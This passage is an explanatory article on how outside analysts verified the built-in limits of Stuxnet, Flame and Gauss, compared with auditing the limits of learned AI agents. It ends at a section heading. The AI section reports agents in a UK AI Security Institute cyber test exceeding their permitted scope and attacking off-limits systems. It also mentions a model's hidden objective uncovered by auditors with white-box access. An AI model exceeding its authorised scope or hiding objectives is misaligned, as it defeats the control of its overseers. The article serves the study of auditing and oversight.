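# Verifying the limits of an autonomous payload from outside: state malware and learned AI agents

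## Checking a program's limits without its authors

Malware is software that damages, spies on or takes control of computers against their owners' wishes. The payload is the part that carries out the program's purpose, while the other parts spread or hide the program. Some malware also has built-in limits. A target test checks certain conditions before the payload acts, such as whether the machine runs a particular piece of factory software. An end date is a date in the program after which some or all of its functions stop. The people who write such programs seldom explain them, so outsiders have had to work out the limits from captured copies. They did so at length for Stuxnet, Flame and Gauss, which came to light between 2010 and 2012. Outsiders now ask similar questions about where autonomous AI systems will act and when they will stop.

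VirusBlokAda, a security company in Belarus, reported Stuxnet in June 2010. According to the American security company Symantec's *Stuxnet Dossier*, the program spread between Windows computers until it reached those that engineers use to program PLCs (programmable logic controllers, the small industrial computers that run machinery). It then altered the code on the PLC and hid the change from the operators. Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected machines by late September 2010, some 60% of them in Iran. *Stuxnet analysis*, which summarizes three years of work by Ralph Langner's team, identifies the target as the gas centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant in Natanz. In June 2012 the New York Times, citing participants in the operation, attributed Stuxnet to the United States and Israel. D'Ascanio (2015) reprints the article as a teaching case in *Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks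 Against Iran*.

Flame was an espionage tool. Kaspersky Lab, a Russian security company, announced it in May 2012 after finding it while looking for a different program on behalf of a United Nations agency. Kaspersky's *The Flame* describes how it took screenshots, recorded sound through the computer's microphone and captured keystrokes. Its operators could also add more modules after infecting a machine. The Washington Post, citing unnamed Western officials, reported that the US National Security Agency, the CIA and Israel's military had built it together. American officials had not publicly discussed the matter, as the news agency AFP noted in *US, Israel made Flame virus to thwart Iran* (2012).

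Kaspersky found Gauss in mid-2012 while analyzing the unidentified parts of Flame. Most victims were in Lebanon. The program stole passwords, including login details for several Lebanese banks, and contained an encrypted payload whose purpose Kaspersky could not determine. Kaspersky's *Gauss* traces the program to the same "factory or factories" as Stuxnet and Flame but does not name a country.

### What a malware analyst has to work with

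Programmers write source code, where variables have names and comments may explain a step. A compiler translates it into machine instructions and discards much of what a human reader would want. *SoK* (2026), a survey of 246 papers on AI-assisted analysis of compiled programs, lists names, data types and design intent among the possible losses. Malware analysts almost always have only the compiled form, which the malware's developers have often scrambled or compressed, according to *Characterizing and Codifying Malware Sophistication* (2026). Reverse engineering means working out what a program does from its compiled form, without its source code or help from its developers.

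An analyst with a captured copy of a program has everything that copy needs to run. The computers Stuxnet targeted probably had no internet connection, so the attackers could not steer the program once it arrived. Symantec inferred that this was why they had put everything the sabotage required into the program itself. Anyone who captured a copy therefore had the whole sabotage routine. A captured copy of Flame gave less assurance, because the operators could send more modules later.

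Analysts have two main methods. The first, static analysis, is reading the instructions without running them. A tool called a disassembler turns the machine code into a listing of elementary steps, and the analyst works out which steps can follow which, and under what conditions. The listing includes branches that would never run on the analyst's own machine, so an analyst can find an end date years before it arrives. The work is slow. Kaspersky needed several months to analyze Stuxnet's roughly 500 kilobytes of code and expected Flame, at 20 megabytes, to take about a year. Encryption can prevent static analysis altogether, as it did with the hidden part of Gauss.

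Dynamic analysis means running the program in a sealed-off computer, usually a simulated one, and recording what it does, such as the files it opens, the settings it changes and the connections it makes. The record shows real behaviour, but only under the conditions of that run. *Exploring Multiple Execution Paths for Malware Analysis*, published by Moser, Kruegel and Kirda in 2007, gives the example of the Michelangelo virus, which delivered its payload only on 6 March. An analyst who ran it on 7 March would have seen no damage. To address this, they built a tool that takes a snapshot of the program whenever it is about to branch on something it has read from its surroundings, such as the date or the presence of a file. When the run ends, the tool returns to the snapshot, changes the value so that the comparison comes out the other way, and lets the program continue. The tool produces a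 list of actions and the conditions under which each one occurred.

### Four claims that need different evidence

Four claims about a piece of malware are easy to confuse: what the sample does, what its makers meant it to do, what it will never do, and whether other copies behave the same way.

By the autumn of 2010, Symantec's analysts had extracted all the code that Stuxnet placed on PLCs and could say which numbers it wrote to which addresses. In the blog post announcing Symantec's *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (2010), they admitted that they could not tell from the code whether an address belonged to a pump, a centrifuge or a conveyor belt, and asked experts in industrial control to get in touch. Learning the code's purpose required matching the numbers against knowledge of real machinery. The dossier's account of how the attackers might have planned and carried out the operation relies even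 less on the code, and the dossier labels it as speculation.

Claims about what a program will never do raise a different problem. Take an invented program that controls pumps and contains these three lines:

```
if pump_model == "K-40":
    if today < 1 March 2031:
        open_valve()
```

An analyst who finds the lines of code that enforce a program's limits can state a rule: these lines open the valve only if the pump is a K-40 and the date is before 1 March 2031. She can check the rule in an afternoon by running the program with a K-40 and then a K-41, setting the clock to 28 February and then 1 March, and watching the valve.

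She cannot conclude from her three lines that the program never opens a valve on any other pump. Another `open_valve()` may sit ten thousand lines further on, behind a condition on the user's name, and all her tests would still have given the same results. Testing more widely would help only a little. Five hundred pump models and twenty years of dates make about 3.65 million combinations, and she did not vary the user's name because she had no reason to think it mattered. The snapshot method of Moser and colleagues can uncover a condition that nobody thought to test, but the number of paths grows quickly. Thirty independent yes-or-no checks in a row already produce more than a billion paths.

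Reading serves her better here. With the whole program in front of her, she can list every instruction that opens a valve and trace the conditions that lead to each one. Her claim of "never" is then only as reliable as that list. It fails if the program has an encrypted section she could not read, if it fetches new code from a command server (a computer from which operators send instructions to infected machines), or if a programming error lets the program reach the valve by some other route. No automatic method can settle such questions for every possible program, and *SoK* also points to this mathematical limit. Careful analysts therefore qualify their negative findings. CrySyS Lab's *sKyWIper (a.k.a. Flame a.k.a. Flamer)* (2012), a report on Flame from a university laboratory in Budapest, includes a table comparing the program with Stuxnet that lists PLC functions as "Not found (yet)".

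Strictly, an analysis holds only for the file that was analyzed, and other copies of the program may differ. To let others check whether they had the same files, CrySyS Lab published hashes of Flame's main components. A hash is a short number that a standard formula computes from a file's contents. If two hashes differ, the files differ, and their rules may differ too. By February 2011 Symantec had gathered 3,280 distinct samples of Stuxnet, which it sorted into three variants. An older variant was found later. *Stuxnet 0.5*, by McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues, dates it to 2007 or earlier and describes a different method of sabotage, closing valves at Natanz, and a single way of spreading. Flame routinely varied from one infected machine to another, so one might have seven plug-in modules and another fifteen.

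### Where the limits of a learned agent may sit

A neural network's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers it uses to turn an input into an output. The weights come from training, which repeatedly adjusts them to improve the network's output on example data, and nobody writes them by hand. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) used four language models with between 24 and 72 billion weights each in an experiment on lie detection.

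Such a model may well behave differently before and after some date, or decline to open valves on some pumps. Any such limit comes from the combined effect of many weights that also serve other purposes. No instruction in the weights states the limit the way the second line of the invented program does, so an auditor can copy out every weight and still have no list of conditions.

A learned agent is a trained model that chooses actions and carries them out through software tools. The model needs surrounding software to do this. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) describes a basic loop in which that software gives the model a prompt, executes the action the model chooses, shows it the result and repeats. *SIA* (2026), a paper on self-improving agents, distinguishes the model's weights, the fixed text that precedes every request, and the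 ordinary code that handles the model's tool calls. A limit may be placed in any of these. For example, a company that wants its coding agent to access only the files in one project folder can train the model to avoid other files, write the rule into the agent's instructions, or have the surrounding software reject any file path outside the folder.

Rejection by the software is the closest equivalent to a target test. An outsider who has the code can read the condition, look for ways around it and test cases it should allow and cases it should reject. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) recommends going further and leaving the file-writing tool off the list the model receives, so that the model cannot request a write. This works only if no other tool can write files, and a tool that runs arbitrary commands usually can, so the outsider has to check every tool. A sound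 barrier also doesn't make up for a weak one elsewhere. Gertler and colleagues point out that a program can stay inside its sandbox, the enforced boundary around the files and networks it may reach, and still destroy everything within it.

An outsider who has an agent's written instructions can read what its designers wanted but can't be sure the agent will comply, which is nearly the reverse of a malware analyst's position. In a cybersecurity test that the UK AI Security Institute began on 25 July 2026, the prompt specified which simulated networks the agents were to attack and named several systems as off limits. OpenAI reported in August that its own models and another laboratory's had still gone beyond the permitted scope in some cases. The institute identified 19 such events, two of them involving OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) argues that safety cannot rest on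 the model or a natural-language instruction alone, and that the surrounding software should be able to overrule the model and wait for a human decision, for example when an agent requests credentials.

With learned agents, a test of one copy may reveal little about another, because two agents can have identical weights but different instructions and software. The effect can be large. Gertler and colleagues cite a set of 50 programming tasks on which Claude Opus 4.5 scored 2% with one company's surrounding software and 12% with another's. They also cite preliminary experiments in which OpenAI found that its models' tendency to break into systems outside a test's scope could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the software and prompt of a released product instead of a research set-up. That figure comes from the developer itself and applies to one evaluation. Some agents can also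 rewrite their own tools and settings during a run, so a hash of every file at the start would not identify the system running an hour later.

So far, the outsider has had every part of the program to examine. Malware analysts usually do, because attackers have to deliver the program to their victims' machines and cannot take back a captured copy. An AI company can keep the weights, instructions and software on its own servers and let customers see only the output. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) defines black-box access as the ability to query a system and observe its output, and white-box access as full access to its internals. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), outside evaluators of the most advanced models often have only black-box access, granted at the developer's discretion. Models such as Qwen and DeepSeek are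 easier to examine because their developers release them at least partly in the open, as *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) notes.

An auditor who can only send queries can try different pumps and dates, but unlike the analyst of the pump program, she cannot read the three lines, take a snapshot or search for a second instruction that opens the valve. The company may also change the system between queries. Casper and colleagues (2024) argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that outsiders need more than this. White-box access would give her the weights, which contain no readable conditions but can still help. Goyal and colleagues cite an experiment in which a team with a model's weights and training data uncovered its hidden objective, while a team limited to queries did not.

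## Stuxnet: how its target was identified

Engineers program Siemens PLCs from a Windows computer running the company's Step 7 software. Step 7 reaches the controller through a library, a file of routines that other programs can call, which Stuxnet replaces with its own version. The false library has the same 109 routines as the real one. It passes calls to 93 of them on to the real library and intercepts calls to the other 16, which include the routines for reading, writing and listing the blocks of code on the controller. The target test that Symantec describes in its dossier runs from inside the false library. On a computer without Step 7, Stuxnet can still spread, but it cannot reach a controller.

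### Three checks on the controller

Every 15 minutes the false library examines the controllers that it has seen Step 7 open. It applies three conditions in order:

1. The controller is a 6ES7-315-2, a model in Siemens's S7-300 series.
2. Its configuration includes a CP 342-5, a module that connects the controller to a Profibus network. Profibus is an industrial standard for linking controllers to equipment such as motors and valves. The code recognizes the module by the value 0100CB2Ch at a fixed position in a configuration block. (The h marks a hexadecimal number, written in base 16.)
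3. The configuration contains the identifiers 7050h and 9500h at least 33 times in total.

The routine modifies the controller only if all three conditions hold. It then writes one of two nearly identical sets of code blocks to the controller, depending on which identifier is more common, and inserts a call to them at the start of the controller's main program.

Analysts could read these conditions before they knew which equipment the numbers stood for. An early edition of Symantec's dossier lists the same conditions and connects the first constant with the CP 342-5, but describes the meaning of the constants in general as unknown. Accounts differ in small details. *Stuxnet* (O Murchu, 2010), a set of conference slides from September of that year, gives the threshold as more than 33 identifiers, while the dossier gives it as 33 or more.

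### From two identifiers to frequency converters

The missing step came from a Dutch Profibus expert who answered Symantec's appeal for help. Symantec's blog post *Stuxnet Breakthrough* (12 November 2010) credits the expert's tips with the advance.

The two identifiers are Profibus identification numbers. Profibus & Profinet International, the organization behind the standard, assigns a number to each type of device that a manufacturer makes, so anyone with a number can look up the maker and the product. 7050h belongs to the KFC750V3 from Fararo Paya, a company in Tehran. 9500h belongs to the NX series from Vacon, a Finnish company. Both are frequency converters, power supplies that control a motor's speed through the frequency of the current they feed it. (Symantec hedged a little on the Iranian product, which "appears to be" one.)

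The third condition therefore requires at least 33 frequency converters from either or both of these companies. Symantec found that another part of the payload can handle six Profibus modules with 31 converters each, or 186 in total. A controller with only one full module would have 31 converters, too few to meet the condition.

Until then, guesses about the target had varied widely. Langner first proposed Bushehr, Iran's nuclear power station. At the end of 2010 he called it "beyond reasonable doubt" that the attackers wanted to delay uranium enrichment by damaging centrifuges. He had dropped the Bushehr idea by January 2011, according to a reader's comment under Schneier's *More Stuxnet News* (2011). Symantec's dossier suggested "a gas pipeline or power plant". The summary of the February 2011 edition still contained that phrase, although some 45 pages later Symantec interpreted part of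 the code as an attack on centrifuges.

Pipelines also use converters, so the converters alone did not rule out a pipeline. The speeds at which they had to be running narrowed the possible targets much further.

### The speeds and the counter

Once on the controller, the payload records the frequency reported in each message from the converters. It is written for values between 807 and 1,210 Hz. Symantec pointed out that few applications need motors to run so fast, and that the United States controls exports of efficient converters above 600 Hz because they can be used for uranium enrichment. It also asked readers what else might use such converters. Albright and Stricker (2010), in *Stuxnet Worm Targets Automated Systems for Frequency Converters*, suggested a type of vacuum pump common in high-technology industries. They thought Symantec's findings were not yet enough to show that the target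 was an Iranian centrifuge plant.

The payload then waits for evidence of steady running. Once a minute it adds the readings that fall in the expected range to a counter, up to a maximum of 60. The counter starts at 1,187,136 and has to reach 2,299,104:

```
(2,299,104 - 1,187,136) / 60 = 18,532.8 minutes, or about 12.9 days
```

Because of the cap, a controller acting alone must wait at least nearly 13 days. If the converters produce only 30 suitable readings a minute, the wait is twice as long, and if they run at 50 Hz, the counter never moves. The counter therefore makes the target test depend on how the plant is operating as well as what equipment it has installed. However, a controller can start before its own count is complete. When one infected controller finishes its wait, Stuxnet's Windows component signals the others on the same network to start, so the attack hits them almost together.

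The usual summary of the range, "between 807 and 1,210 Hz", may state a limit that the code did not fully enforce. Some converters report in tenths of a hertz, and the code allows for this. For the Vacon version, the early edition of the dossier gives the comparison as a value from 807 up to 1,210, or a value of at least 8,070. Taken literally, the second condition has no upper bound, so a converter reporting 15,000 tenths of a hertz, or 1,500 Hz, would also count.

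After the counter reaches its threshold, the payload waits two more hours and then suspends the controller's normal program. In the Vacon version, the first attack lasts 15 minutes and sets the maximum frequency to 1,410 Hz. The payload then lets normal operation resume. About 27 days later, a second attack lasts 50 minutes and sets the frequency to 2 Hz and then to 1,064 Hz. The two attacks then alternate. The 27-day wait fits a counter that restarts from zero, since 2,299,104 readings at 60 a minute take 26.6 days.

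The operators' screens show nothing unusual during an attack, but analysts who studied the same code disagreed about why. According to Symantec's dossier, Stuxnet records the earlier frequencies and plays them back to the monitoring software. Langner (2013), in *To Kill a Centrifuge*, calls this a common misconception. He argues that the recording belongs to a different payload, and that in this one the screens keep showing the last values in the controller's memory because the program that would update them has stopped.

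### The match with Iran's centrifuges

A gas centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning uranium hexafluoride gas in a rotor, so that the heavier uranium collects towards the wall. Iran's standard centrifuge at Natanz was the IR-1. On 9 December 2010, *The Stuxnet Computer Worm* (Kerr, Rollins and Theohary, 2010), a briefing for the US Congress, still described Stuxnet's actual target, "if any", as unknown.

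Two weeks later, Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, compared the payload's numbers with what officials had told them about the IR-1. They worked at the Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group that follows nuclear programs. The Vacon version lists 1,064 Hz as the motor's nominal frequency and returns the motor to that frequency after slowing it down. A government official had given the institute the same figure for the IR-1 in mid-2008, two years before VirusBlokAda reported Stuxnet, so nobody could have adjusted it to fit the code. A second official close to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors visit the plant, put the figure at 1,065 Hz.

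The upper figure of 1,410 Hz also fits. At 1,064 Hz, the wall of an IR-1 rotor moves at about 334 metres per second. Wall speed is proportional to frequency, so at 1,410 Hz it would be 334 × 1,410 / 1,064, or about 443 metres per second. The aluminium rotor can withstand 440 to 450 metres per second.

It is less clear whether a rotor would reach 1,410 Hz. The payload commands the Vacon converters to accelerate by 0.3525 Hz per second for most of the attack, which adds about 317 Hz in 15 minutes. A rotor starting from 1,007 Hz, where Iran often ran its machines to reduce breakage, would reach 1,324 Hz, and one starting from 1,064 Hz would reach 1,381 Hz. Albright and colleagues thought the rotor might break anyway if it passed through a frequency at which it resonates.

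All of this required knowledge of the plant, because the code contains the number 1,410 but not the diameter of a rotor or the strength of its aluminium.

### Fifteen groups in the second payload

Stuxnet carries another payload, for a larger Siemens controller called the S7-417. The payload's data matched Natanz more closely than the speeds had. The plant connects its IR-1 centrifuges in cascades of 164. Within a cascade, centrifuges working side by side form a stage, and each stage passes slightly enriched gas up to the next stage and depleted gas back to the previous one.

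In early January 2011, Langner wrongly described a cascade as 164 machines in a single line. From patterns in the 417 payload's data, he concluded that a major goal was to reduce the plant's output of enriched uranium. Later that month, his *Applying Aqazadeh's revelations to Stuxnet forensic analysis* (2011) used a better model of the plant. Gholam Reza Aqazadeh, a former head of Iran's nuclear program, had said in a 2006 television interview that an IR-1 cascade had 15 stages. Scientists had used this and other details to calculate the ideal number of machines in each stage. Langner found that the 417 payload sorts the numbers 1 to 164 into 15 groups whose sizes rise and fall in much the same pattern as the calculated stages, but in reverse order.

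Symantec published the group sizes in February 2011, together with the number of machines in each group that the payload would attack:

| Stage | Machines | Attacked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 8 | 6 |
| 6 | 10 | 8 |
| 7 | 12 | 10 |
| 8 | 16 | 13 |
| 9 | 20 | 14 |
| 10 | 24 | 0 |
| 11 | 20 | 14 |
| 12 | 16 | 13 |
| 13 | 12 | 10 |
| 14 | 8 | 8 |
| 15 | 4 | 4 |

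The second column adds up to 164 and the third to 110. Stuxnet's data matched the calculated ideal well but not exactly. The largest stage, with 24 machines, was fifth in the ideal cascade and tenth in Stuxnet's data. In a perfect mirror image, it would have been eleventh.

Evidence from the plant removed most of the doubt. Press photographs of the Iranian president's visit to Natanz in April 2008 show a control-room screen with the layout of a cascade, and its counts match Stuxnet's exactly. In *Another Piece of the Stuxnet Puzzle*, Schneier (2012) considered the link conclusive after watching Langner present it. Langner's 2013 paper also gives stage 10 as the feed stage at Natanz, where fresh gas enters, so the order was probably reversed only because the plant numbered its stages from the other end. Other industries may run motors at about 1,064 Hz, but it is much harder to think of another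 reason to divide 164 devices into these 15 groups.

### Was the 417 payload switched off?

Symantec knew about this payload in 2010 but did not describe its behaviour, because the code appeared not to work. The payload needs a block of data called DB8061, which holds the values to write to the plant's devices, but the function that should build the block is missing. When the installation routine calls that function, Windows raises an error, and the routine continues as though the block existed. The routine copies the payload's other blocks to the controller but never adds the instruction that would start them. Symantec's *Updated W32.Stuxnet Dossier Available* therefore does not state the code's exact behaviour or purpose.

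Langner (2011) thought it implausible that anyone had disabled the payload on purpose. He suggested that DB8061 might belong to the plant's own control program, in which case the attackers would not have needed to supply it. The few coding errors his team had found looked normal for about 12,000 lines written under time pressure. In his laboratory, Stuxnet's library kept checking controllers for another of the payload's blocks, which would make little sense if the payload had never been loaded onto a controller. He claimed only that nobody outside knew whether the code had run at Natanz.

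Even an inactive payload could affect controllers at unrelated plants. The early dossier notes that the 417 routine checks very little beyond the controller model and the presence of three configuration blocks. According to the later edition, Stuxnet would still copy its inert blocks to a controller that passed these checks and modify two parts of its configuration. If an unrelated plant had a block numbered DB8061, Stuxnet could also overwrite three bytes of it, which Symantec warned might disrupt the controller. Anyone who read only the 315 checks would have wrongly concluded that Stuxnet left all other controllers untouched.

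### What Stuxnet 0.5 added

McDonald and colleagues answered the question about DB8061 in February 2013, when they published their analysis of Stuxnet 0.5. This version contains the missing function, and therefore a complete 417 payload. Someone had submitted it to a public malware-scanning service in November 2007, 19 months before the attackers compiled the earliest of the three variants that Symantec already had.

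The function builds DB8061 from the labels that the plant's engineers gave to valves and sensors in their Step 7 project. These labels also make up a much narrower target test than the one for the 315. Each has to contain:

- a code for the type of device, such as a valve or a pressure sensor
- a module name from A21 to A28
- a cascade, given as a letter from A to R or as two digits
- a device number that fits the cascade's layout

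Public descriptions of Natanz mention modules A24, A26 and A28. The letters A to R allow for 18 cascades, the number in a Natanz module. In one permitted format, the device number gives a stage from 1 to 15 and then a machine within that stage. The code rejects any machine number above the stage's count in the table. A cascade must also have 163 or 164 centrifuge valves. The function scores the cascades it finds and enters only the top six in DB8061. It repeats the whole procedure whenever an engineer loads a new configuration onto the controller.

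A factory elsewhere with enough Vacon converters running at 1,000 Hz would pass the later test for the 315. To pass the test for the 417, it would need to name its valves the way Natanz did. The code doesn't rule that out, but an outsider can be far more confident that the 417 payload would act at only one plant. The test's precision also made the attack fragile, because new labels or a different number of machines per cascade could have stopped it at Natanz.

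The payload then waits for the plant to settle, which can take about 30 days. Among other things, every cascade must either have been running for at least three days or be shut down. One cascade must have run for more than 35 days, or all of them together for more than 297 days. Between three and seven of the first 21 auxiliary valves must have opened in the previous two days, and most of the pressure readings must be normal. When all the conditions hold, the code records 21 seconds of sensor readings to replay during the attack.

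The code then closes the valves on 110 of the 164 machines in each of the six cascades. The feed stage stays open, so gas keeps flowing in. Once the pressure near that stage exceeds five times the expected value, or after about two hours at most, the code opens nearly all the auxiliary valves, blocks changes for about seven minutes and resets itself.

*Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (Institute for Science and International Security, 2013) estimates the gas pressure at an IR-1's rotor wall at 20 to 30 torr (normal air pressure is 760). Five times that pressure is 100 to 150 torr, and at room temperature uranium hexafluoride turns solid at about 130 torr. A solid deposit could unbalance the rotor and wreck it. The institute was unsure whether the gas could still leave through the ends of the cascade. If it could, the damage would depend on a short surge just after the valves close.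 Langner thought the gas could not leave, because the attack shuts every machine in the first two and last two stages.

Stuxnet 0.5 showed that Symantec was right about the missing block, which belonged to Stuxnet and not to the plant's program. By 2013 Langner too described the 417 payload in the later versions as present but no longer executed. Symantec was wrong, however, to call the payload unfinished in its 2011 dossier, where it cited test code and cases that did nothing. The attackers had finished the payload years before, and later versions carried the remains. In the dossier's early edition, Symantec had come closer to the truth when it guessed that the attackers might have disabled the code after disappointing results.

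The discovery also corrected Langner's account by showing that the complicated payload came before the simple one, which changed motor speeds. His team had first assumed that the two worked together, with the complicated one disabling the plant's protection system while the simple one changed the speeds. Later they believed that the simple one came first.

None of these mistakes came from misreading an instruction. An analyst with only a 2010 copy could count the machines and work out the waiting times, but could not tell whether a piece of code was an abandoned draft or a retired weapon. Nothing in that copy would have revealed the test on the valve labels. McDonald and colleagues wrote that other versions were known to exist but nobody had recovered them, so there may be other target tests that no outsider has read.

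### Whether Natanz met the conditions

In late 2009 or early 2010, Iran removed about 1,000 centrifuges at Natanz, roughly six cascades' worth. According to IAEA figures, the problems were concentrated in module A26, where 11 of 18 cascades were disconnected by February 2010. Albright and colleagues considered Stuxnet a reasonable explanation. They also considered a batch of badly made centrifuges, but that would not explain why the machines took so long to fail. A neighbouring module, A24, showed no obvious damage. Iran may have replaced broken machines there quickly, or the module may have had too few of the right converters to trigger an attack.

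The institute could not find out which converters either module used. Iran had bought from several suppliers, including German and Turkish ones, and had not declared the make to the IAEA. It had also not let inspectors see the control equipment closely enough to identify the controllers. So at the end of 2010, outsiders knew every condition that a 315 controller had to meet but could not confirm that any controller at Natanz had met them.

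## Stuxnet: limits on spread and end dates

Besides the controller checks that determined where its payload would act, Stuxnet had rules for which Windows computers it would infect and until when. Many of these rules use values from a configuration block, at least 744 bytes of data that Stuxnet carries alongside its code. The block holds dates, waiting times, on-off switches and the addresses of the command servers.

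### The date in the installer

When a copy of Stuxnet starts on a new computer, it checks the version of Windows, exits if the machine is 64-bit, and otherwise runs its main installer. Symantec described the installer's steps in order. It confirms that the configuration block is valid, looks for a marker in the Windows registry (the system's database of settings), and then reads a date stored 140 bytes into the block. If the computer's clock is past that date, the installer exits without infecting the machine. In simplified form:

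```
if clock > config.setup_deadline:
    exit()
```

The installer repeats the comparison after it has written its first files to the disk.

Securelist's *The Day The Stuxnet Died*, an article on Kaspersky's research site, gives the date as it appears in the file: `00 c0 45 4c 9c 51 cd 01`. Windows stores the least significant byte of a number first, so an analyst reads the bytes in reverse order:

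```
01 CD 51 9C 4C 45 C0 00 (hexadecimal) = 129,849,696,000,000,000
```

Windows counts time in steps of 100 nanoseconds from the start of 1 January 1601. A day has 864,000,000,000 such steps:

```
129,849,696,000,000,000 / 864,000,000,000 = 150,289 days
```

The count reaches 1 January 2012 after 150,114 days. Another 175 days lead to midnight at the start of 24 June 2012.

The value converts to a whole number of days, with no remainder. A random number of this size would do so about once in 864 billion tries, so the bytes alone are good evidence that somebody chose a calendar date. The code confirms that they are a date, because it compares them with the clock.

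Schneier (2010) gave Stuxnet's 2012 end date in *The Story Behind The Stuxnet Virus*, about 20 months before that date arrived.

### What stopped on 24 June 2012

Kaspersky and Symantec reported the same end date for Stuxnet, 24 June 2012, but described different effects. Kaspersky wrote that Stuxnet would stop infecting USB sticks, while Symantec wrote that the installer would exit. These accounts are compatible, because Symantec also found a check against the date in the routine that copies Stuxnet to a newly inserted stick. An infected computer would stop passing the program on by USB, and a copy that reached a clean computer would not install itself.

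*Stuxnet Under the Microscope*, a report by the Slovak security company ESET, goes further and says that after a set time the worm "becomes inactive and deletes itself". Schneier had written much the same. Stuxnet does contain a removal routine, which restores the original Siemens library and deletes the program's drivers and files. But ESET's remark about deletion comes from a list of the configuration block's contents, and neither ESET nor Symantec describes any code that starts the removal routine when the date passes. According to Defense One's *Stuxnet's kill switch seen as unusual feature* (2012), Liam O Murchu of Symantec said in June 2012 that the code would still run but would no longer copy itself to USB sticks. Symantec's account is better supported because it follows the installer step by step.

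The disagreement matters most for computers that Stuxnet had infected before the date. Each time such a computer starts, a driver loads Stuxnet into Step 7 and other programs. The driver's settings, which ESET decoded, bypass the installer and call the routines that infect projects and USB sticks. The false Siemens library also stays in place, and Symantec lists no date among the conditions the library checks before modifying a controller. So it seems that an engineer's computer infected in 2010 could still have infected a suitable controller in 2013.

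A PLC that already carried the payload did not need the Windows computer, because a PLC keeps running its program after engineers disconnect the computer that loaded it. Symantec's description of the payload includes a counter, several waits and a return to the starting state after each attack, but no end date. Eric Byres of Tofino Security Products told TechNewsWorld in July 2012 that Stuxnet was "neutered, rather than dead", because code already in the PLCs would go on working. Stuxnet's removal routine would not have removed that code, since none of the steps that ESET lists touches a PLC. It would have removed the false library that hides the added blocks, so an engineer who looked could have found them.

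Stuxnet's routes over a local network have their own end dates. It uses a flaw in the Windows print spooler only before 1 June 2011. It uses an older flaw in the Windows Server service until 1 January 2030, provided that the computer's antivirus definitions date from before 2009. An infected machine might therefore have kept sending copies to its neighbours long after June 2012, but each copy's installer would have read the receiving computer's clock and exited. Stuxnet would still have installed itself on a computer whose clock was wrongly set to 2010.

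### Rules for USB sticks

Stuxnet also limits how it uses each stick. Before copying itself, it checks that:

- it has not just infected the same stick
- it has been on the computer for less than 21 days
- the stick has at least 5 megabytes free
- the stick already holds at least three files

Stuxnet deletes its files from a USB stick once the stick has infected three computers. The *Follow-up Analysis Report on the Stuxnet Worm* by Antiy Labs, a Chinese security company, says that the program also checks whether it is on an internal network by trying to connect to the internet, and that its use of USB sticks depends on the result.

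Stuxnet applies different rules to Step 7 projects, the folders in which engineers keep a controller's program. It infects only projects that somebody has used within the past three and a half years, and it skips the example projects that Siemens supplies.

### The marker 19790509

Stuxnet's installer looks for the number 19790509 in a specific place in the registry and exits if it finds it. An analyst can confirm this by setting the value on a test machine, but the marker's purpose is harder to determine. Schneier wrote that Stuxnet sets the value itself after infecting a computer so that later copies can detect the infection. Symantec left open whether the value marked infected machines or machines that Stuxnet was not to infect.

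Symantec's account of updates favours the second possibility, that the marker protected machines the attackers wanted to spare, perhaps their own. When Stuxnet finds a newer version of itself in an infected Step 7 project, it runs that version's main installer, which also checks for the marker. If Stuxnet wrote the marker on every computer it infected, the marker would block those updates.

The number also looks like a date, 9 May 1979. On that day a firing squad in Tehran executed Habib Elghanian, a prominent member of Iran's Jewish community, and some commentators took the marker as a sign of Israeli authorship. Symantec mentioned the execution but warned against drawing conclusions about who wrote the program, because attackers would naturally want to implicate someone else. Schneier made the same point. Cluley, in *19790509*, noted that the actress Rosario Dawson was born and the Grateful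 Dead played a concert on the same day.

Kaspersky found a similar coincidence in Duqu, an espionage program related to Stuxnet. Part of a number in Duqu's code can be read as 24.06.82, exactly 30 years before Stuxnet's end date. The evidence that this number and Stuxnet's 19790509 represent dates is much weaker than the evidence for 24 June 2012. Stuxnet's installer only tests whether the registry value equals 19790509, so any other number would have worked, and Kaspersky did not report that Duqu compares its number with a clock.

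### Two end dates in version 0.5

McDonald and colleagues found that Stuxnet 0.5, the older version that attacked valves, stops contacting its command servers after 11 January 2009 and stops spreading after 4 July 2009. The code checks the date in several places.

For almost six months between those dates, the program could still infect new computers but would no longer contact its operators for instructions. The operators could still have changed its behaviour by bringing in a newer version on a USB stick, because copies on the same network pass updates to one another. They compiled the next known version on 22 June 2009, 12 days before the older one was due to stop spreading.

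As with the later versions, the published analysis gives no end date for the code on the controller. After each attack, the 417 payload resets itself and waits again.

### How far Stuxnet spread

Symantec's figure of about 100,000 infected computers comes from Stuxnet's reports to its command servers, which Symantec monitored from 20 July 2010. By 29 September, the infected computers were using more than 40,000 internet addresses in over 155 countries. The true total was higher because the count left out computers that could not reach the servers, probably including the ones that mattered most to the attackers. New reports from Iran also stopped on 22 August, most likely because Iran had blocked the connections.

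A second source of evidence, a log inside Stuxnet's configuration block, showed the routes by which it spread. Each time Stuxnet infects a computer, it records the time, the computer's name and network domain, and usually its addresses. The next copy inherits the whole log, so a single sample lists every computer in its line of descent back to the first. In September 2010, Symantec had too few samples to do much with these logs. Six other companies, including Microsoft and Kaspersky, then contributed samples.

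The combined 3,280 samples recorded about 12,000 infections, all of which traced back to ten initial infections in five organisations, each with a presence in Iran. The attack began on 23 June 2009, 12 hours after the attackers compiled the program. Three of the ten initial infections came from one USB stick, which somebody plugged into three computers on 11 May 2010. Stuxnet deletes itself from a stick after three infections, so this case fits the rule, but a single stick is weak evidence that the limit works.

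The logs cover only the lines of infection that the companies happened to collect, and their timestamps depend on the clocks of the infected machines. Symantec found the timestamps believable because they agreed with the compile times and version numbers in the code.

### Why the rules did not contain it

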